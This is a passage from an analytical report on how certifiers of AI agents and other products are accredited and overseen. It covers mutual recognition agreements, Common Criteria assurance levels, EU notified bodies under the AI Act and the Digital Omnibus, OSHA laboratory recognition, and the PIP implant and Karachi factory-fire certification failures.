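The agreement let the two sides keep different rules. A European laboratory could test a product against American requirements, and the American authorities had to accept the result. Each side named the assessors on its own territory and was responsible for their competence, but the other side could challenge any it thought incompetent. In the United States, the standards agency NIST had a duty to name some of these assessors, and it did so with the help of a programme for recognising accreditation bodies (NIST, 2004). The American government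 thus used accreditation to decide whom to name, but the obligation to accept the results came from the agreement.

The mutual recognition agreement between the US and the EU worked unevenly. Laboratories used the parts on telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility. For electrical safety, the American workplace regulator OSHA insisted on its own programme for approving laboratories, and the Europeans suspended that part in the early 2000s. The part on medicines had little practical effect for almost twenty years. Regulators who will be blamed for a contaminated drug want evidence about the foreign inspectors, even when a trade agreement is in place. The two sides replaced the medicines part in 2017, after their inspectors had spent several years observing and assessing each other's systems. By July 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration had recognised the inspectorates of every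 EU member state for human medicines.

Brexit is an even clearer example of the difference between competence and legal recognition. Until the end of 2020, notified bodies in Britain could carry out the checks that EU law requires for products such as medical devices and machinery. They lost that status on 1 January 2021 because Britain had left the legal system that gave their certificates effect, and its new trade agreement with the EU contained no general recognition of each other's assessors. Nobody had found them incompetent. Manufacturers had to move their certificates to notified bodies inside the EU. BSI, a large British certifier, had set up a notified body in the Netherlands in time.

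UKAS remained in the European recognition agreement throughout. Under Article 11 of Regulation 765/2008, national authorities in the European Economic Area must accept the equivalence of accreditation bodies from that area that have passed EA's evaluation. French authorities must therefore accept certificates and reports from organisations accredited by Ireland's body if it has passed, but they are not obliged to accept those from organisations accredited by UKAS, even when UKAS has passed the same evaluation. Britain continued to accept the EU's CE marking for many products, though the EU did not reciprocate.

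Recognition by peers therefore gives a buyer of AI agents some assurance that a certifier is competent, but a vendor has to read the law to find out whether a foreign regulator will accept the certificate.

### Common Criteria and its ceiling

The nearest precedent for software is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), a standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The vendor states what the product protects and against which threats. A laboratory checks the product against those claims, and a national certification body, usually part of a government, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

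Government agencies from about thirty countries have signed an arrangement to recognise these certificates. It falls between the two kinds of recognition described above, because governments run it but, by its own terms, it is not legally binding. A participant can refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its own law or national security. Before the group accepts a new certification body, experts from other participating countries follow its work on actual products, which brings them closer to what is being certified than the peer evaluators who visit an accreditation body.

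The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which describe how deeply the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. At EAL2 the laboratory examines some of the design, tests the product and looks for weaknesses that an attacker of basic ability could exploit. At EAL4 it also examines source code and considers a more capable attacker. EAL7 requires formal mathematical verification of the design.

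Until 2014, participants recognised certificates up to EAL4. A new version of the arrangement lowered the general ceiling to EAL2, though recognition also covers checks on how the vendor fixes flaws. Certificates can now be recognised up to EAL4 only if the product was evaluated against a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements and tests that experts from several countries have written for one type of product. A laboratory can still evaluate a product at EAL5, but other countries need not recognise the part of the evaluation above the ceiling.

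The cap exists mainly because deeper evaluations are harder to compare. Two laboratories following the same list of tests should get much the same result. When they search source code for unknown weaknesses, the result depends heavily on the evaluators' skill, which an agency in Canada has little way of judging in another country's laboratory. Another reason was that vendors were paying for long evaluations that many governments did not find useful. Governments also prefer to rely on their own experts for the most sensitive systems.

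European practice supports the explanation about comparability. A smaller group of European countries recognised much higher levels for smart cards and similar devices. In that field, a few specialised laboratories shared attack methods and met regularly, so each knew how the others worked and could trust their judgement. The EU has since begun to replace that arrangement with a certification scheme under its own law.

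The drawback of the ceiling is that a fixed set of tests, though easy to compare across borders, doesn't cover everything an attacker might try. Certifiers of AI agents face the same choice in a more awkward form. A repeatable test of known attacks would be the easiest part for other countries to recognise, but the buyer would often learn more from an open-ended attempt by skilled people to make the agent misbehave.

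### Four ways to end the chain

The chain ends in a loop, because accreditation bodies evaluate one another. This peer evaluation works well against a single bad member, since the other members understand the job and a lax body devalues the recognition they all share. But they also have reasons to keep quiet. A public failure embarrasses the whole group, and an expulsion disrupts trade and may damage relations for years. Peer evaluation offers even less protection against a mistake that every member makes. If no accreditation body knows how to judge a tester of AI agents, they can all pass one another in good faith.

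State authority ends the chain by giving someone the final decision. The EU has formally recognised European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) as the body that runs peer evaluation under Regulation 765/2008, and the European Commission sends an observer to EA's council. A minister or a court can demand documents and dismiss people. But a state cannot acquire technical knowledge by passing a law. It may also want its own exporters' certificates accepted abroad, which would discourage it from exposing weak certifiers at home.

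Liability applies after something has gone wrong. A court can decide whether a certifier was careless in a particular case, and who lost money as a result, without judging the certifier's general competence. The prospect of such a case gives certifiers and their insurers a reason to be careful. ISO/IEC 17011 also requires accreditation bodies to have arrangements for covering their liabilities. However, the person who relies on a certificate often has no contract with the certifier. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold a negligent auditor liable to a lender who had relied on the client's accounts, because it feared unlimited claims. Some later courts have been more generous to people in the lender's position, but contracts can cap damages, and a bankrupt certifier may be unable to pay them.

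The fourth way is for users to refuse the certificate. Aviation regulators abroad did this when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator that had certified it did, and browser makers do it when they withdraw trust from an issuer of website certificates. Users can do this without settling who should check the certifier, but they need enough evidence to doubt the certificate and some other way to proceed. A small accounting firm choosing an AI agent may have neither. It can decline to buy the agent, but that will have little effect on the certifier.

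Liability and refusal have an advantage over peers and the state because they can respond to what happened to people who relied on the certificate. A customer who has lost money asks whether the rules did any good, while a peer evaluator mainly asks whether an accreditation body followed them. So a chain can reasonably end with a body that nobody accredits if people outside the chain can see its failures and hold it liable for them, or at least stop using it. Peers and the state are still needed for the long periods when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

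### Authority from law, procedure and results

Even a final checker needs other people to accept its decisions. They may do so because the law gave it the job, because it treats people fairly, or because its decisions turn out well.

Legal authority is the easiest to establish. Anyone can look up the British government's appointment of UKAS. Fair procedure takes more work, but people care about it. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with police and courts. He found that their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the process had been fair, even when the outcome went against them. Accreditation bodies have many rules to make their procedures fair, such as giving applicants the right to object to an assessor and to appeal, and having someone other than the assessor make the decision.

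In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes authority that comes from people's participation in decisions from authority that comes from solving their problems. There is much less evidence that accreditation has the second kind. EA publishes the number of evaluations, person-days and nonconformities, but these figures don't measure whether certified products hurt fewer people or certified companies lose less data.

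Legal appointment does not guarantee that a body is useful, and a private body with no legal standing can have an excellent record. In the BBA dispute, UKAS had legal authority and an appeals process, but neither gave a builder any evidence about the certificates.

### Ritual and self-support

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, doubts that procedure leads to results as often as people assume. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he describes how auditing spread through British public life from the 1980s, including into hospitals and universities. Auditors can seldom observe quality directly, so they check an organisation's own systems for controlling quality. The organisation learns to produce records that auditors can check. These records may have little to do with the real work, or the real work may change to suit them. Either way, the audit reassures people without showing that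 anything has improved. When an audit fails, people usually respond by demanding more auditing.

Accreditation fits this description well. For a management-system certificate, a certifier checks a company's procedures, an accreditation body checks how the certifier does this, and an evaluator checks how the accreditation body does its work. All three could work conscientiously while the company's AI agent leaked client data.

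One good reply to Power's criticism is that some accredited work is tested on its results. APAC requires its members to ensure that accredited testing and calibration laboratories take part in proficiency testing where relevant and practicable. Several laboratories measure the same item and the organiser compares their answers, so inaccurate results show up even when a laboratory's paperwork is in order. Certifiers of management systems have no routine equivalent, so the criticism applies to them with more force.

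The other reply is that checking can change behaviour even if it is partly ritual. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with similar ones it had not picked. The inspected workplaces went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries. But the inspectors worked for the government, could impose fines, and looked at the workplace itself. The result shows that inspection is not always empty ritual, but we can infer much less from it about private audits of a company's procedures that the company itself pays for.

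Allison Loconto and Lawrence Busch make a different criticism in *Standards, Techno-Economic Networks, and Playing Fields* (2010). They treat standards, certification and accreditation as a single "tripartite standards regime" that helps create the markets it is supposed to check. Each part gives people a reason to trust and pay for the others. A new standard creates work for certifiers, certifiers need accreditation to be credible, and a working accreditation system makes it easier to launch the next standard.

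The system's rules partly support them. IAF/ILAC require an accreditation body to have evidence that it promotes the recognition arrangements as a condition of belonging to the system. Global ACI asks governments to write its arrangement into their regulations. None of this is improper, but the organisations that vouch for the system also promote it.

Many useful institutions support themselves in this way. Scientists review each other's papers and doctors examine future doctors, and few people consider medicine a fraud because of it. Mutual recognition also benefits exporters, who can have a product tested once instead of in ten countries. But these systems need outside evidence that can expose their mistakes. In medicine, patients visibly recover or die. In accredited testing, rival laboratories can see when one of them gets a wrong answer. A voluntary certificate for an AI company is checked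 much less against outside evidence, because no regulator has to rely on it and nobody routinely compares certified companies with uncertified ones.

Publishing peer evaluation reports would be an easy first improvement. IAF/ILAC already require people's names to be removed before an approved outsider may read a report, and removing the certifiers' confidential information as well should not be much harder. Some accreditation bodies might become more guarded with their evaluators, but a body that asks the public to rely on its judgement of other organisations has a weak case for keeping evaluations of its own work from the public.

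## How governments appoint private certifiers: notified bodies and the EU AI Act

European law forbids the sale of some products until an independent certifier has approved them, so governments choose the certifiers. A national authority appoints a firm and notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which is why the firm is called a "notified body". Notified bodies have long assessed lifts, pressure vessels and medical devices. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives them only a small role in assessing AI, because most companies selling high-risk AI systems may assess those systems themselves.

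### Essential requirements, standards and the CE marking

Until the 1980s, European product laws often contained the technical details, and governments could spend years agreeing on them. In 1985 they decided that the law would set essential requirements and private standards organisations would write the details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities must then presume that a product built to it meets the requirements the standard covers, though they can still prove otherwise. A manufacturer may choose another solution, but then has to show that it meets the requirements.

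The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The maker of a CV-screening system can learn very little from this about how many good candidates it may reject. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If the standards never arrive, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption of conformity unless the Commission publishes a reference to that standard for this purpose.

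The law also determines who must check a product. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that most EU product laws choose from eight standard procedures, called modules A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment itself. Under module B, a notified body examines the design, and under module H it approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. Legislators are supposed to pick the least burdensome module that suits the product and its hazards.

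After the assessment, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement, and the manufacturer remains responsible for it. Under the EU's general rules, a notified body's identification number follows the letters only if that body was involved in checking production. A marking without a number can therefore mean either that the manufacturer did its own assessment or that a notified body examined only the design, under module B. A buyer can check by asking for the declaration of conformity, which has to name any notified body that took part.

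### How a certifier becomes a notified body

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, includes the full procedure for appointments. A testing firm applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. A Danish firm that wants to assess facial-recognition systems, for example, applies to the Agency for Digital Government. In its application, the firm describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI it claims to understand.

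If the firm has an accreditation certificate from the national accreditation body, it attaches the certificate to its application. Otherwise it must send documents proving that it meets each requirement, and the notifying authority must verify them. A member state can also leave the assessment and monitoring of applicants to its accreditation body. Hungary has made its accreditation authority the notifying authority itself.

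According to Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, EA recommends that firms assessing AI systems under the Act's own procedure be accredited to ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. A firm accredited only to certify companies' AI management systems would lack the usual credential, because the work includes examining the AI system's technical documentation.

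The firm must be independent of the companies it assesses, anyone else with an economic interest in their systems, and their competitors. It must not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It can subcontract work, but needs enough expertise of its own to judge what the subcontractors did. It normally has to carry liability insurance. The people at the notifying authority who assess the firm must not be the ones who decide whether to appoint it.

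If the authority approves, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited and two months if it is not. If any of them objects, the Commission consults the parties and decides. Two weeks is hardly long enough to investigate an accredited firm, so the other states mostly trust the accreditation body and the peer evaluation behind it. For medical devices, the EU added joint assessments by experts from several countries after the scandal over PIP breast implants, but the AI Act's own procedure has none.

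The Commission then gives the firm an identification number, or uses the one it already has, and lists it in a public database called NANDO (New Approach Notified and Designated Organisations). The entry shows which activities the appointment covers. The Danish firm could now certify facial-recognition systems for sale throughout the EU, and a provider in any member state could hire it. ("Provider" is the Act's word for a company that sells an AI system, or puts it into use, under its own name.)

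### Monitoring and removal

The notifying authority can demand any relevant document from a notified body, including its clients' documentation. If the authority has good reason to think the body no longer meets the requirements, it must investigate without delay, and it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the appointment. The Commission can also investigate. If it finds that a body is unfit and the member state does nothing, the Commission can remove the body. This helps protect against a government that shields its own certifiers, though someone first has to give the Commission a reason for doubt.

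A provider may choose any notified body with the right scope, so it could look for a lenient one. To make this harder, notified bodies must tell each other which certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. But the duty does not cover abandoned applications, so a provider that expects a refusal may be able to avoid having one reported by withdrawing its application first.

The Act gives buyers more protection than UKAS's rules gave builders in the BBA case, where existing certificates stayed valid by default after the suspension. Under the Act, the authority must assess how a suspension or withdrawal affects existing certificates, and have the notified body cancel or suspend any it should not have issued. After a withdrawal, the others stay valid for nine months, but only if a national authority confirms that the AI systems pose no risk and another notified body agrees in writing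 to take them over. The national authority can extend this period by up to a year in total.

### Which AI systems need a notified body

The path below gives the result for most AI systems. The first answer that matches ends it.

| Question | Answer that ends the path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does Article 5 prohibit the system? | Yes | Nobody may sell it, whatever an assessor finds |
| 2. Is the AI a safety component of a product covered by Section A of Annex I, or itself such a product, and does the product need third-party assessment? | Yes | High-risk. The provider follows the procedure in the product law, usually with a notified body |
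| 3. Does Annex III list the system's intended use? | No | Not high-risk, so no conformity assessment |
| 4. Does an exception in Article 6(3) apply because the system poses no significant risk? | Yes | Not high-risk. The provider documents its reasons and registers the system |
| 5. Is the use a biometric one, listed in point 1 of Annex III? | No | High-risk. The provider assesses itself under Annex VI |
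| 6. Has the provider fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications? | No | A notified body assesses the system under Annex VII |
| | Yes | The provider chooses between Annex VI and Annex VII |

Of the eight areas of use in Annex III, only biometrics can involve assessment by a notified body. This area includes remote identification, categorising people by their physical features, and emotion recognition. The other seven include education, employment, critical infrastructure and access to essential services such as credit. Vehicles, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery are outside the Act's assessment route because separate laws govern their assessment. A public authority replaces the notified body if a biometric system that needs an Annex VII assessment is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

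Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation, and no outsider reads any of it before the system goes on sale.

Annex VII is much more demanding. A notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data where necessary. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for the trained model, including its parameters. This is much more access than the audits of AI management systems described earlier require, since a certifier in those audits may issue a valid certificate without seeing the code. The notified body then carries out periodic audits, and its certificate for a biometric system lasts at most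 four years.

The AI Act lets providers assess most high-risk systems themselves. According to its recitals, the EU limited the role of outside certifiers at first because they knew product safety but had little experience with this kind of risk. That caution is reasonable, because a certificate from a firm that does not understand the system could be worse than none. But Jacobs and colleagues point out that the self-assessment procedure in Annex VI has no equivalent to the later audits in Annex VII, even though many AI systems change after sale. Each provider must still monitor its system, but nobody outside the company routinely checks that it does.

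The EU can change this without passing a new law. Article 43 lets the Commission extend Annex VII, or parts of it, to the other seven areas. It must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### AI inside products that already need approval

The Act handles AI in regulated products differently, to spare manufacturers two separate assessments. Section A of Annex I now lists eleven EU laws, on products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. If a company sells software that helps doctors find tumours in scans, and medical-device law requires a notified body to assess it, the same body checks it against the AI Act's requirements as part of that assessment. This applies even if Annex III also lists the use.

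A product classified as high-risk does not always need to be examined by an outsider. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option when the product contains high-risk AI, provided it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It cannot use the option until those standards or specifications exist.

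Relying on older laws also creates gaps. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which need no notified body even when they are of a dangerous type. For those devices, the answer to question 2 of the path is "no", so an AI safety component in one is not high-risk under the Act and the high-risk requirements do not apply to it.

Their other main objection was that many product procedures examine only the product. An AI system can get worse after it is sold, so they wanted assessors to check the provider's quality management as well, and to keep checking after the sale. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have added an assessment of quality management but dropped the examination of the AI system itself, which they considered just as bad. The final law requires both and adds the periodic audits from Annex VII.

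### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, is best known for delaying the high-risk rules. The rules for appointing notified bodies had already applied for almost a year by then.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
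| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under the eleven product laws to apply for appointment under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

Many systems already on sale will be exempt from the requirements at first. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling more units without an assessment unless the design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. AI agents are unlikely to stay the same for long, so the exemption should help their providers less than it helps lift makers.

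The main change for certifiers is a simpler application. Where a product law already provides for a single application, a firm can use it to seek appointment under both that law and the AI Act, and undergo one assessment for both. A firm appointed under several product laws needs to apply only once for the AI Act.

Notified bodies under the eleven product laws can also assess AI before they are appointed under the AI Act, if the authority that appointed them has already checked their independence and competence against some of the Act's requirements. This avoids a period in which nobody could approve a medical device containing AI. But the article only requires them to apply for appointment by 28 January 2028, while the recital describes a power that lasts 18 months, so a body still waiting for a decision in February 2028 might not know whether it could continue assessing AI.

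Machinery has moved to Section B of Annex I, so the Act's own assessment procedure no longer applies to it. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A warehouse robot controlled by an AI agent would come under those rules.

### How many authorities and notified bodies exist

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their notifying authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that, a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 had not announced any authorities for the Act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, found that as of 17 June 2026 only nine states had appointed both a notifying authority and an authority to police the market: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia.

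Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither authority. The other twelve states had draft laws, announcements or one of the two authorities, but the institute's list shows no notifying authority in office in any of them. So 18 of the 27 states, including France, Germany, Poland and Spain, appear to have had no notifying authority more than ten months after the deadline.

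Germany's upper house has since cleared the country's implementing law, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a statement from the trade association of German inspection firms. The government's draft gave both roles to the Federal Network Agency.

No equally reliable figure exists for how many notified bodies have been appointed under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 35* explains that the Commission must keep a public list up to date, so a buyer should check that list in NANDO rather than rely on a certifier's own announcement. The June figures at least show which states could have appointed such bodies, since a state without a notifying authority cannot notify anyone. Austria and Greece had no such authority, so even a fully competent certifier there would have had nowhere to apply.

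The Omnibus partly fixes this. An authority that appoints notified bodies under one of the eleven product laws now also handles the single application for the AI Act, unless its government chooses another authority. This should help medical device certifiers most. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports their concern that some states are behind in appointing the authorities they need. The change does not help firms that want to assess only biometric systems.

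### A hiring agent on the path

Suppose a company in Dublin builds a hiring agent on another company's AI model. The agent searches for candidates, ranks applications, writes to the most promising people and books their interviews.

Article 5 does not prohibit this, but it would if the agent also judged candidates' emotions from their faces on video. The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment. Hiring a notified body would not lift the ban. The agent is also not part of a regulated product, so the next step is to check Annex III, which lists recruitment.

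The Act's exceptions to high-risk status do not apply to this agent, because it ranks people by evaluating their personal data. That is profiling, and the exceptions never cover a system that profiles people. A tool that only booked interviews for people whom a manager had already chosen might qualify, because the Act excepts narrow procedural tasks. The agent is therefore high-risk, and because its use is not biometric, the provider assesses it under Annex VI.

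From 2 December 2027, the provider must write the technical documentation, carry out the three checks in Annex VI, sign the declaration, attach the CE marking and register the agent in an EU database. An employer would then receive an agent that had a valid CE marking but that no outsider had examined. The national authority can investigate the agent later and order changes, but it may not learn of a problem until rejected applicants complain. Applicants seldom know how an agent ranked them.

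Eight months later, the company replaces the underlying model. It must repeat the assessment if this is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that either affects compliance and was not planned for in the first assessment, or alters the agent's intended purpose. The company is the first to judge whether the change qualifies. It therefore has an incentive to describe future model upgrades in its original documentation, so that they count as planned.

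### Where agents and general-purpose models fit

The Act has no separate class for agents. It classifies a system by its intended purpose, so being able to spend money or delete files does not in itself make an agent high-risk. An agent that works on an accounting firm's client records would leave the path at question 3, because Annex III does not list bookkeeping. It would need no conformity assessment and would get no CE marking under the Act.

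There is a good argument for classifying AI systems by their intended purpose, since the same software can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. This works less well for an agent that can do almost any office task. If a manager tells a general office agent to rank job applicants, the employer may have changed the agent's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then have to carry out the conformity assessment. The agent's original vendor normally has to provide information and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. Every vendor of office agents has a reason to put that prohibition in its terms, and a small employer would struggle to write the technical documentation without the vendor's help.

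Agents appear in one place, a list of codes added by the European Union's Omnibus that notifying authorities use to describe what each notified body can assess. Some codes describe the product or biometric use, and others describe the technology. The last technology code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Another covers generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models, which include most of today's agents. Authorities will have to decide whether such an agent needs one code or both. Their decision affects which notified bodies may assess it, but neither code makes an assessment compulsory.

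General-purpose models, such as those behind most agents, are outside the notified-body system. The EU chose its own officials, in the Commission's AI Office, over private certifiers to supervise the companies that develop these models. On 2 August 2026, the office gained the power to demand access to the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

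The AI Office also supervises many systems whose provider developed the underlying model. If the model's developer sold the hiring agent, the AI Office would supervise it instead of the Irish authorities, but the developer would still do its own assessment under Annex VI. If the system were a biometric one that needed outside assessment, the Commission would be responsible for that assessment before sale. It would have to give the work to a notified body, which would act on the Commission's behalf, although the developer would pay that body directly.

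For other agents, national authorities remain in charge. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* acknowledges that effective enforcement depends on member states appointing these authorities and giving them enough resources. This matters more for self-assessed agents than for certified ones, because self-assessed agents get their first outside check after they are sold.

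### The American laboratory programme

Since 1988, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has recognised private laboratories, such as UL, that test and certify workplace products. OSHA's rules require employers to use certified equipment in many categories, most of them electrical.

A laboratory applies to OSHA for recognition covering particular test standards and sites. OSHA's staff assess the laboratory, and the agency publishes its preliminary finding for public comment before deciding. Initial recognition lasts five years. The laboratory must be independent of the equipment's makers and sellers, and it must inspect factories as well as test samples. It certifies products under its own mark, which buyers can identify more easily than a four-digit number.

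OSHA decides for the whole country, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as a single national accreditation body. If one notifying authority rejects a European certifier, the certifier could set up a company in another member state and apply there, although the other governments and the Commission could object.

OSHA also requires an outside check in some cases where the EU does not. A European manufacturer can assess the electrical safety of an office printer itself, but an American employer generally needs one that a recognised laboratory has certified. The EU asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations, and OSHA refused in 2010. OSHA's programme does not cover AI agents, and recent US laws and bills on licensing AI verifiers are separate from it. Still, the comparison shows that governments decide separately how carefully to appoint certifiers and whether to require companies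 to use them. The AI Act, for example, has detailed rules on who may become a notified body but does not require the provider of a hiring agent to use one.

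## Four certification failures and which link broke

Certifiers and regulators have approved medical devices, clothing factories, building products and aircraft that later injured or killed people. Courts and official inquiries have examined some of these approvals in much more detail than an accreditation body normally would. In the four cases here, a recognised authority had approved the checkers, but what went wrong varied a good deal.

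### Breast implants filled with industrial silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants worldwide. From 1997 its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a testing company that the German authorities had appointed. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and its design file, which described implants containing an approved medical gel. PIP filled most of them with a cheaper industrial silicone that it mixed itself.

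TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. Employees hid the industrial silicone before the visits and showed the auditors records for the approved gel. The auditors did not test finished implants or check the purchasing records, where they could have noticed that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors found the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

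Several hundred thousand women had the implants. Health authorities found no link with cancer, but the implants ruptured more often than other brands, and many women had them surgically removed. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison for fraud in 2013. PIP was insolvent, so women who wanted compensation sued its certifier.

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. The court answered in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that the directive then in force imposed no general duty to make unannounced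 inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records.

The court added that a notified body must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply, but an auditor who never opens the purchasing records is unlikely to come across that evidence. A notified body could do everything the directive generally required and still miss a fraud like PIP's, so some of the blame belongs to the people who wrote the directive. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient can sue one.

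National courts disagreed on liability. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017) called TÜV Rheinland's experience in them a "nightmare". In France, a commercial court in Toulon ordered the company in 2013 to compensate distributors and about 1,600 women. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, but the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent. German judges dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 but accepted in 2020 that patients could in principle sue a notified body for breaching its duties.

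TÜV Rheinland has always maintained, correctly, that PIP deceived it too, but patients expect an outside check to detect deception. The Paris ruling came eleven years after the inspectors found the silicone, too late to protect PIP's customers, though liability may have made other notified bodies more careful.

The EU changed the rules before the courts settled the claims. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies audit device makers unannounced at least once every three years. It also recommended that they compare the quantity of raw material a manufacturer bought with the number of devices it made, a check that would have exposed PIP. A new medical device regulation, which applied from May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years, along with tests of samples.

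Under that regulation, every notified body for medical devices also had to reapply for appointment and pass the new joint assessment. There were around 80 such bodies in 2012. About 20 had the new appointment when the regulation began to apply, and around 50 had it by 2025. Mergers and Brexit account for part of the fall, so it does not mean that 30 bodies were incompetent. The shortage caused long queues for certificates, and the EU had to extend the deadlines for devices approved under the old rules.

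### A factory certified three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire trapped workers in the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi. Early accounts put the death toll at nearly 300, later ones at more than 250. According to Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012), the Italian certification company RINA had issued the factory an SA8000 certificate on 20 August. SA8000 is a standard for working conditions, including child labour and health and safety.

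Social Accountability International (SAI), an American non-profit, owns the SA8000 standard and had set up the accreditation body, Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS). The Express Tribune reported that SAAS had accredited 21 certifiers for the standard. One of them, RINA, had certified about 100 companies in Pakistan. RINA had subcontracted the audit to a local firm, Renaissance Inspection and Certification Agency. A foreign clothing buyer who trusted the certificate therefore depended on auditors whom SAI, SAAS and perhaps RINA's head office had never watched at work in that factory.

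SAAS accredited certifiers for only one standard, and the owner of that standard had created SAAS. Its position was therefore closer to that of AIUC, which approves the auditors for its own AI standard, than to that of a national accreditation body like UKAS. Such a body knows the standard well, but finding serious faults in its certifiers also damages the product its parent organisation promotes.

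The factory had barred windows and too few fire exits, and it was operating illegally, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*. The group adds that SAI's own report on the fire found that the auditors had missed falsified documents and had not been allowed into parts of the factory. Without seeing those parts, the auditors could not know whether people could escape from the building, and they should have refused to recommend a certificate until they had seen them.

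According to Liberation News, a socialist newspaper, an SAI spokesperson acknowledged that the factory's managers knew about the inspection in advance. Survivors said managers had coached them to lie to the inspectors and threatened to dismiss anyone who mentioned unsafe conditions. Inspectors interview workers to find problems that documents don't show, but interviews cannot do this if managers have time to coach the workers and the workers fear for their jobs.

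In a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, RINA maintained that the factory had met the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards showed very different conditions. Managers could have locked a door or filled a corridor with stock in two months, but it is less likely that a building with enough exits lost them in that time.

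In 2020 a court in Karachi treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* criticised the ruling for leaving the owners unpunished. The auditors could not have predicted arson, but they were supposed to check whether workers could escape a fire, whatever its cause.

Most of the consequences for the certifier came from inside the scheme. RINA and SAAS together reviewed RINA's work, although SAAS's own oversight was also in question. SAAS and a search and rescue association looked into the fire and 17 other certified facilities in Pakistan, according to an SAI statement carried by 3BL Media. RINA says the standard's fire safety requirements later became stricter.

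Victims had little success in holding RINA to account. In 2018, human rights, labour and consumer groups complained about the company to the Italian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA*, 2018), but the mediation ended without a settlement. The main buyer, the German retailer KiK, had already agreed in 2016 to pay more than $5 million to the injured and to bereaved families.

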